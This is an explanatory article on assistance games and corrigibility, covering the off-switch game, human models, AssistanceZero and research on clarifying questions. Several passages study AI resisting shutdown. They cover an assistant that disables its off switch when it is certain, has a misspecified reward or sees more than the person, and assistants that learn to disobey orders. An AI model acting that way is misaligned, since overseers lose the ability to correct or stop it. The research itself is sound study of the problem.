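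In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pragmatic assistant, arguing that a literal one can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks, here called the square and the tower. At a certain point, the square needs its next block at the side, while the tower needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A block at the side is the only sensible move for the square and one of two for the tower, so a literal robot treats it as favoring the square by at most two to one. If the robot began more than two thirds sure of the tower, it finishes the tower whatever the person does.

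A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tower would have put the block on top, so a block at the side must mean they want the square. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this works in one step whenever each goal can have its own distinguishing action, and they confirmed it in simulation. They argue that it gives people more control, even when those people don't intend to teach. This seems right for someone who learns how the robot reacts, but a newcomer who wants the tower and happens to start at the side could get the square. Milli and Dragan warn about this kind of error.

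### Why uncertainty is a reason to accept correction

An assistant that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to let the person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider an assistant that does not know U, the value of its plan to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth E[U], switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the assistant off. A person who knows U allows the plan only if U is positive, so announcing it is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

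After one onion, for example, fetching the pot immediately is worth 5.64 points. If the assistant first announces that it will fetch the pot, and the cook stops it whenever the pot is wrong, the plan is worth 10 × 8/11, or 7.27 points, because the cook's veto prevents the harmful fetches and no others.

The argument assumes that the assistant's reward is the person's reward, and that the assistant thinks its plan could either help or harm. It also assumes that the person knows which it is and decides accordingly, and that the benefit of the veto outweighs the loss from waiting for the decision. Finally, the person's decision must be the assistant's only source of further information. Otherwise, as the off-switch paper acknowledges, the assistant might do better to disable the switch, learn about the goal some other way and then decide for itself.

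Announcing the plan can still be worthwhile if the cook sometimes makes mistakes. If the cook gives the wrong answer with probability e, announcing is worth (80 − 98e)/11, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 18%. But if the assistant were 99% sure of soup, the cook's error rate would have to be below 0.6%. An assistant that is completely certain will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person is fallible, the assistant will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

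An assistant should not always defer. In an example from the off-switch paper, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In the paper's calculations, the person gained most when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the assistant more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

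### Objections

The person may not know the goal. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study people who are still learning what they want by trying the options. Someone who orders a dish to find out whether they like it has not revealed a preference for it, and their veto is also weak evidence of what they want. The goal may also change between rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows this, but only if the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins.

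A more serious objection is that the true goal may lie outside Θ, the set of goals the assistant considers. Suppose the cook is making onion bread, which needs neither the pot nor the bowl. The assistant still divides all its belief between soup and salad, and after five onions it is more than 99% sure of soup. When the cook then tries to stop it from fetching the pot, the assistant treats this as a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that such errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey therefore suggests looking for systems that shut down on command as long as one small, verified part of the program works, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

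Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when an assistant should follow orders. In their setup, the person gives an order at each step and the assistant decides whether to carry it out. An assistant that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders. If the person sometimes orders the wrong thing, an assistant with a correct model can learn what they want and do better by occasionally disobeying. As the assistant learns more, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway.

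Those results depend on a correct model of what the person cares about. In the simulations, the person cared about ten features of each action. When the assistant's model left some of them out, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than an assistant that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the assistant obeyed more and still learned to choose better actions than the ones the person ordered. It is therefore safer for the assistant to consider too many possible goals than too few.

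Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model, given each order alone, would have chosen the same action. With a good model, this should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the assistant keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. It seems a sensible precaution, though real people's mistakes may be less regular than the simulated ones.

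The assistant's model of the person may be wrong even if its list of goals is complete. If it thinks the cook answers wrongly 20% of the time, it will fetch the pot without asking. If the true figure is 5%, that decision loses 1.19 points. One of the methods Milli and colleagues tested avoids this problem. It picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, ignoring any earlier belief about those preferences, and its choices stay the same whatever error rate it assumes. This is guaranteed only for people who make small mistakes more often than large ones, in the way the model expects.

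Finally, a rational person may not see enough to decide well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the person and the assistant different partial views of the situation, and shows that the assistant can then have reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, if a pot is boiling over while the cook is in the next room, the assistant may do better to turn down the heat than to ask. An assistant that can observe everything the person observes has no incentive to defer at all, because it can learn nothing new from the person's decision.

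## What the assistant must assume about how people behave

The kitchen examples so far used invented probabilities for what a cook with each goal would do. A real assistant gets these probabilities from a human model, a program that predicts what a person with a given goal would do next.

### How one action can support different goals

Suppose a cook is equally likely to want tomato soup or onion soup. The tomatoes are on the counter, while the onions and the pots are in a cupboard across the room. The cook starts by picking up a tomato.

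If cooks are efficient, this suggests tomato soup, because someone making onion soup had a better reason to go to the cupboard. But suppose that in recordings of real cooks, 60% of those making onion soup start by moving the tomatoes out of the way. Only 30% of those making tomato soup start with the tomatoes, because most of them fetch a pot first. The probability of tomato soup is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 33%, so the same tomato is evidence for onion soup. If cooks simply pick up whatever is nearest, it is evidence for neither. (These numbers are invented too.)

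*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case in a simulated grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. Someone who plans far ahead would take the lower path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward, so their path is no evidence about the top one. In the simulations, the kind of irrationality mattered much less than whether the program modeled it correctly.

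Small errors in the human model are less worrying. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that, under mild assumptions about how people really behave, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, a designer doesn't need a perfect model, and improving the model improves the inference.

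### Noisily optimal people

The most common model in this research assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes slip, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This is called the Boltzmann model:

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b; θ))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

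In the kitchen, suppose starting with the tomato is worth 2 points to a cook making tomato soup and starting with the cupboard is worth 1, with the values reversed for onion soup. With β = 1, a cook making tomato soup picks up the tomato first 73% of the time and a cook making onion soup does so 27% of the time, so seeing the cook pick it up raises the assistant's belief in tomato soup from 50% to 73%. With β = 10, the same observation raises it above 99.9%, so an assistant that overestimates β will stop watching too soon.

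The Boltzmann model needs no recordings of people, only a reward for each possible goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that it also tolerates many kinds of error in the designer's assumptions, whereas a model of perfectly optimal people tolerates none. Its main weakness is treating each mistake as independent of the others. If a cook always clears the counter first, the model counts each repetition of the habit as further evidence that the cook likes tomatoes.

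*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) modifies the standard model to allow for consistent habits and to adapt to one person over a short episode. The modified model predicted people's behaviour better. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models limited memory as one cause of mistakes. Its assistant estimates how quickly a user forgets and times its help to match, but it has so far been tested only with simulated users.

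### Imitation of recorded people

Behaviour cloning trains a program on recordings of people's behaviour to predict a person's next action from the current state. It can pick up habits that a designer might not think to write down, such as clearing the counter first. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) calls it the standard way to model people when data are available.

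Programs trained to copy human players tend to be weaker than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a chess program trained on games between people. The version that copies players rated 1900 to 1999 seems to play below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. This suggests that copying captures intuition better than planning. But the version that copies the weakest players seems to play better than they do, probably because averaging over many players removes their individual blunders.

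Errors also accumulate. One wrong prediction can put the simulated person in a situation that the people in the data rarely faced, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. A model that predicts single actions well can therefore predict poorly how someone will finish a long task.

### Imitation combined with planning

The method piKL starts from a cloned policy and improves it by planning ahead, with a penalty for straying too far from what people do. Jacob and colleagues define the quantity that the simulated person maximises as

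expected reward − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ is the cloned policy, π is the new policy, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a single choice, the solution makes the probability of each action proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). A very large λ gives back the cloned policy, and a λ near zero gives a person who always takes the best action. If τ makes every action equally likely, the result is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ.

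With the kitchen's recorded habits and point values, and λ = 1, a cook making tomato soup picks up the tomato 54% of the time, and a cook making onion soup does so 36% of the time. An assistant that sees the cook pick up the tomato then believes there is a 60% chance the cook is making tomato soup, compared with 33% under the cloned model and 73% under the Boltzmann model.

In chess, adding planning to the strongest Maia raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly only slightly, from 53.2% to 54.3%, but made it a much stronger player. With some settings, it won more than 90% of games against the version without planning and still predicted people better. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varied λ to represent players of different skill. However, piKL needs recordings, a reward, a way to simulate the consequences of each action, and someone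 to choose λ.

All three models assume that the person's policy is fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person and the assistant both learn over many rounds. The paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best pair of policies, minus a loss per round that shrinks over time. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. But the guarantee still assumes that the person behaves in a particular way, by following the prescribed algorithm.

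### A building game with more than 10^400 possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of human models in an assistance game. In their simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, but only the person can see the plan. Each position holds one of ten types of block, counting air, and players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one. The plans are houses that people designed for an earlier study, and the researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training. Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer.

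Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The resulting assistant did almost nothing. Early in training it knew little about the plan, so most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong and lost points. The shared reward also rose and fell with the simulated person's actions, which made the effect of the assistant's own actions hard to detect. Under these conditions, the easiest thing to learn was to stop building. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, gave it extra training in choosing block types and removed the network's memory. This version built 7% of the house. But it no longer shared a reward with the person, which could give it a reason to keep the person from building.

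Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero needs to know the reward and the next state, but here both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

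- **Action:** how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks.
- **Value:** how much reward is still to come.
- **Goal:** the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- **Next human action:** the probability of each thing the person might do next.

The method can handle 10^400 plans because its goal output gives a probability for each block type at each position, rather than for each plan. With 1,100 positions and ten block types, that is only 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to estimate the reward because every block scores separately. If an empty position has an 80% chance of needing stone and a 20% chance of staying empty, placing a stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 points on average. If the chance of needing stone were below 50%, it would be better to leave the position empty.

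Each simulation in the tree search goes as follows:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the action output rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new arrangement of blocks and estimate the reward from the goal output.
4. Repeat until the sequence of actions is one that the search has not tried before, then use the value output to estimate the rest of the reward.
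5. Use the total to update the score of every assistant action in the sequence.

After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. Training then moves the action output toward the search's choices and the value output toward the rewards that followed. Because the partner in training is a program, the researchers know its true plan and can correct the goal output directly. This gives a much clearer signal than the shared reward. Without the network's memory, the assistant built nothing useful.

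The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a cloned human model as the partner.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the changes above | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the action output, so its advantage comes from what it learned rather than from extra computation during the game.

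### Which human model trains the best assistant

For the cloned models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers compared eight human models, four of which appear here.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
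|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy for people building alone, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what they did. The two models based only on reward predicted people badly and built far too fast. The cloned model was the best predictor but built too slowly, as we would expect if its errors accumulate. piKL predicted almost as well. It worked at close to human speed, partly because the researchers chose the strength of its planning with human speed in mind.

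They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the reward-based models the worst. In this game, at least, the model that best predicted single actions was not the best training partner. The piKL models also planned as if the assistant would do nothing, so an assistant trained with them never practised with someone who left work for it or deliberately showed it what to do.

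### The test with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the AssistanceZero assistant, trained with piKL, with one trained by imitation. The imitation assistant first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the plan, then learned to copy the experienced helper from the recordings. When piKL simulated the person, the imitation assistant built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%.

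Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert, in varying order and without being told which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, since it would break the remaining wrong blocks after someone broke one or two.

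This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated partner can help real people, even when the human model is based on only five people. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual ways of training AI. The imitation assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million time steps. The researchers also did not run a full comparison with RLHF. They argue that raters would struggle to judge single actions in this game, because more than half of an assistant's actions are movement.

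The task left out some of the hardest parts of helping people. Participants could see a fixed plan as a transparent outline over the building site, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted and didn't change their minds halfway. The assistant also couldn't ask questions.

### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how the method could apply to conversation. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. The human model would be a language model told to act as someone with that task, perhaps after further training on real chats. Another language model, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

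*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational assistance game and points out that AssistanceZero and earlier methods cannot handle goals written in ordinary language. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates how a user with each intention would reply, and the assistant compares the likely results of asking and acting. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a different human model from the one that played the user, but they have not yet tested REVOIR with real users.

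Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested which model of a human user an assistant should train with. They trained copies of a small language model in simulated conversations, where the assistant could not see the user's intention but the judges could. One copy practised with a language model told to play a user. Another practised with a model trained on what real people had typed to chatbots, which is behaviour cloning applied to conversation. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side.

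People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the cloned user 58% of the time over the untrained one, and 57% of the time over the role-player's assistant. As in Minecraft, recordings of real people produced a better training partner, though Suh and colleagues did not test a counterpart of piKL. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulated user to rate each of the assistant's messages as well as reply to it.

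The usual practice of training language models on human preferences may make them worse at predicting how people behave. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 language models with versions that had this further training, using more than 10,000 decisions that real people made in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The original models predicted these decisions better by nearly ten to one. The result reversed in settings where people are more likely to follow norms, so the best choice of model depends on the situation.

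Language models also have trouble inferring what a user wants. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests for shopping, programming and professional work, such as "I need something to keep him busy" for a toy excavator. After a chance to talk to a simulated user, the models ranked the true task first among 15 candidates 22% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the kind of work, compared with 48% for people in the same position. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so newer models that reason at length may do better. Further training improved a small model, but it still did worse than people.

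## Asking the person: clarifying questions and rewards for whole conversations

An assistant that is unsure of the person's goal can watch, announce its plan or ask. The value of a clarifying question is the assistant's expected reward once it knows the answer, minus its expected reward from acting now. The question is worth asking only if this value outweighs the disruption to the person.

### What a question is worth

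Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the net value of a question q as

net value(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b) − c

Here b is the assistant's current belief, and V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y, b_y is the belief after hearing y, and c is the penalty for asking the question.

In the kitchen, fetching the right vessel earns 10 points and fetching the wrong one loses 6. After one onion, fetching the pot earns an average of 62/11 (5.64) points. If the assistant asks "soup or salad?" and the cook answers correctly, it always fetches the right vessel and earns 10, so the question is worth 48/11 (4.36) points before subtracting the penalty for asking. After a second onion, the assistant is already 88% sure of soup, and asking is worth only about 1.97 points.

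By comparison, watching one more action after the first onion added 0.73 points, and announcing the plan added 1.64. An answer adds more than a veto because it also directs the assistant to the right vessel.

The assistant should keep asking as long as the benefit of some question outweighs the burden of asking it, and then act. In this example, a question is worth 16 points times the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong. If the penalty for interrupting is 3 points, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 81% sure, which means after one onion but not after two. If the penalty for the wrong vessel were 60 points instead of 6, a question would still be worth 8.63 points after two onions, so the same confidence threshold would not suit both cases.

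Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities in the formula. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn against choosing questions by how much they reveal. Asking the cook about a favourite herb might reveal a lot about their taste but nothing about which vessel to fetch. They also point out that the person may be able to correct the assistant afterwards. If fetching the wrong vessel and swapping it loses only 2 points, the question is worth 0.55 points after one onion, and the assistant should usually just act. In their experiment with a small language model, only their own method, REVOIR, needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. But REVOIR looks only one question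 ahead, so it could stop asking too early when two answers are useful only together.

### Why models answer instead of asking

As Laidlaw and colleagues noted, judging single replies discourages questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who wants a program to split a text file into words. In one possible reply, the assistant writes finished code that also removes common words, which the user did not want. In another, the assistant first asks about choices like this. A language model judging helpfulness rated the finished code higher. Both replies scored zero when judged only on whether the code worked, since the first was wrong and the second contained no code.

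Wu and colleagues therefore reward each reply according to how the whole conversation turns out. They call this the multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

In this formula, m is the reply, h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal and f is the rest of the conversation. The average, E, is over the ways the conversation could continue. Training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several possible replies to the same message.
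2. For each reply, a second language model plays a user with goal g, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. They do this several times, since the conversation could go in different directions.
3. A program scores each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these rewards.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

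R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as the original article or the correct answer to a maths problem. Length counts the text that the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. The length penalty plays roughly the same role as c in the kitchen example, but it can never exceed 1. Interactivity is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

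In the file-splitting example, this reward was clearly higher for asking, especially when the simulation ran two or three turns ahead. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns gave a good balance between results and computation.

### How well CollabLLM worked

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to edit documents, write code and solve maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They compared the trained model with the original and with a version told to ask clarifying questions. The table shows results from simulated conversations. Its figures for the trained model are for the version trained on pairs of better and worse replies, with new conversations generated during training.

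| Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document editing | 46 | 62 | 92 |

On average, CollabLLM's task scores were 18.5% higher than those of the model told to ask questions, but this is a relative gain from a low starting point. For code, the gain was two percentage points. Conversations also became shorter in all three tasks. The large rise in interactivity is weaker evidence, because training rewarded the model for high ratings of that kind.

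The study with real people is more informative. Each of 201 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The satisfaction figure appears to be the percentage-point difference between the 56.9% of CollabLLM's users who rated their document "very good" and the 39.3% of the original model's users who did. CollabLLM's average gains over the better of the two other assistants were much smaller, at 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction on ten-point scales, according to *CollabLLM*, a summary by Microsoft, where several of the researchers work.

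People spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model told to ask questions, although extra questions could easily have slowed the work. One participant said the model told to ask "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore seems to have taught CollabLLM something about when to ask that the instruction did not teach the other model. But a CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information, so training did not fully solve the problem.

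Wu and colleagues also measured both kinds of mistake by giving the models questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to current models, which are far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B. The training also used a language model to simulate users, and real users may behave differently.

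### Whether agents ask when a request is incomplete

Newer tests hide part of what the user wants and check whether the agent discovers it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software problems and used a language model to remove many of the details. Another language model played a user who had the full description.

Agents rarely asked clarifying questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete problems. Strong encouragement reduced this to 18%, and the model asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the complete problems. Qwen 3 Coder, which is comparably good at programming, never asked under any of the instructions. When agents had to interact, they solved up to 74% more of the incomplete problems than without interaction.

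More questions did not necessarily help. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only for what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often wasted questions on code details a user was unlikely to know.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, a test in which an agent writes a short program from a vague description. The agent can first talk for up to ten rounds with a simulated user who can see the reference program, and it succeeds only if its program passes all ten hidden tests. During training, a second model that can also see the reference program scores each of the agent's turns. This model can give a good question a high score as soon as the agent asks it, so the method, unlike CollabLLM, does not need to simulate the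 rest of the conversation.

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest ColBench score so far. In its method, a coding agent supervises a smaller model's training and adjusts the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings along the way.

| Model | ColBench programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without conversation | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o with conversation | 40.4% |
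| Llama-3.1-8B with conversation | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after EAU | 60.0% |

Conversation more than doubled GPT-4o's success, and after training, small models matched or outperformed much larger ones. However, the larger models had no special training for this test, and the table does not include the strongest current models.

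In Qian, Liu and colleagues' *UserBench* (2025), agents planning travel for a simulated user must interpret hints as well as ask questions. A traveller who wants direct flights, for example, might say only that they keep a tight schedule. In the main test, no model drew out more than 26% of the traveller's preferences by asking, and the best score was 0.33 out of 1. When agents could suggest several options and receive credit for the best one, GPT-4o drew out only 13% of the preferences by asking, but its score rose to 0.71, so an agent can score well by offering many guesses.

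A later set of tests, from *UserRL* (2025), includes a travel task scored the same way. Cai and colleagues list scores of 0.57 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.62 for their trained Qwen3-4B on this task. These scores do not show clear progress since UserBench, because GPT-4o-mini scored 0.17 on the original main test and 0.60 on the newer one.

### Asking too much or too late

An agent that asks about everything will miss little but annoy its user. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) therefore measures both precision, the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps that it asks about. The combined score, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a task has four gaps and an agent asks ten questions, three of which each address a different gap, its precision is 30%, its recall is 75% and its score is 43%. Training a model with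 32 billion parameters on a version of this score improved its questions and its success at the tasks, including in areas it had not been trained on.

The timing of a clarifying question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 steps building a report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at different points. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts on the set of tasks where timing mattered most.

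| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

By the 30% mark, learning the goal had lost about three quarters of its benefit. Learning the data source near the end was worse than never learning it, perhaps because the agent then had to redo work with few steps left.

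In a separate test, where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, the first questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came about halfway through, which is too late to help when the goal is missing. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but this seems harsh because every task had something missing, although agents could finish some tasks without it.

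Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the trade-off between getting better results and taking up the user's attention. Each question carries a penalty of 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. For example, asking a shopper for a price that is already on the product page is avoidable, but asking for their size may not be. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users, with either no limit on questions or a limit of one, two or three.

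Limiting the agent to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% and the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A limit of one question reduced the demand by 73% and the score by 7.1 points. Questions beyond the third added only about 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a user who would give up more than that to avoid one unit is better off with the three-question limit. This is the stopping rule from the kitchen example, applied to measured values.

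Telling agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%. A filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' method did not cut it at all, possibly because it rated questions by how much they revealed about the user rather than how much they would improve the result.

Some newer models ask much better questions. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. But agents can still ask too few questions. In the shopping task, they discovered only 31% of the shopper's hidden requirements on average, even with no limit on how many they could ask.

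### The burden on the person, and careless answers

The main objection to asking is that questions take time and attention, and people may not answer carefully. The burden seems to depend largely on which questions the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring, and question length made little difference. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the result. They did not find checking it significantly more or less demanding, or rate the responses as significantly more useful.

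Careless answers make asking less useful, but the assistant can allow for them if it has a reasonable estimate of how often the person answers wrongly, which it may not have when they first meet. If the cook answers wrongly 10% of the time, the soup-or-salad question is worth 2.76 points after one onion, down from 4.36, and only 0.37 after two. There is no point in asking once the cook's answer is more likely to be wrong than the assistant's own best guess, because the assistant should then ignore the answer. This happens at an error rate of 27% after one onion and 12% after two.

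People may also ignore a question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a small study in which only one of ten participants directly answered an AI's questions about their health concerns. The questions sometimes appeared in the middle of long replies, and participants said they did not always notice them or think them essential. In an earlier round, where people more often read the whole reply, nearly everyone answered. Asking a short, separate question would probably fix much of this, but it would not help someone who has not yet decided what they want.

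## Preferences that are unformed or that change during the work

Most methods described so far assume that the person has a fixed preference (θ in an assistance game) and that the agent only has to infer it.

This assumption can fail in three ways. A cook may not have decided between soup and salad. A cook who wanted soup may switch to salad after learning that there are no onions left. The assistant may also talk the cook into salad because a bowl is easier to fetch than a pot.

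### Preferences that the person has not formed

A clarifying question is useless if the person has no answer yet. If the cook knew which dish they wanted, asking "soup or salad?" after one onion was worth 4.36 points. An undecided cook says "I'm not sure" whichever dish they would end up preferring, so asking interrupts them without changing the assistant's belief. Letting the cook taste both could be worth up to 4.36 points, before subtracting for the time it takes.

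*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies this idea to shopping. A new hiker who has never heard of lug depth (how deep the tread on a boot is) cannot say what depth they want. In the paper's user model, CoPref, users can state their preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples to judge an "experience" feature, and need an explanation to judge a "credence" feature, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric.

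In a test of the model, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so we don't know whether these preferences would have lasted until the purchase.

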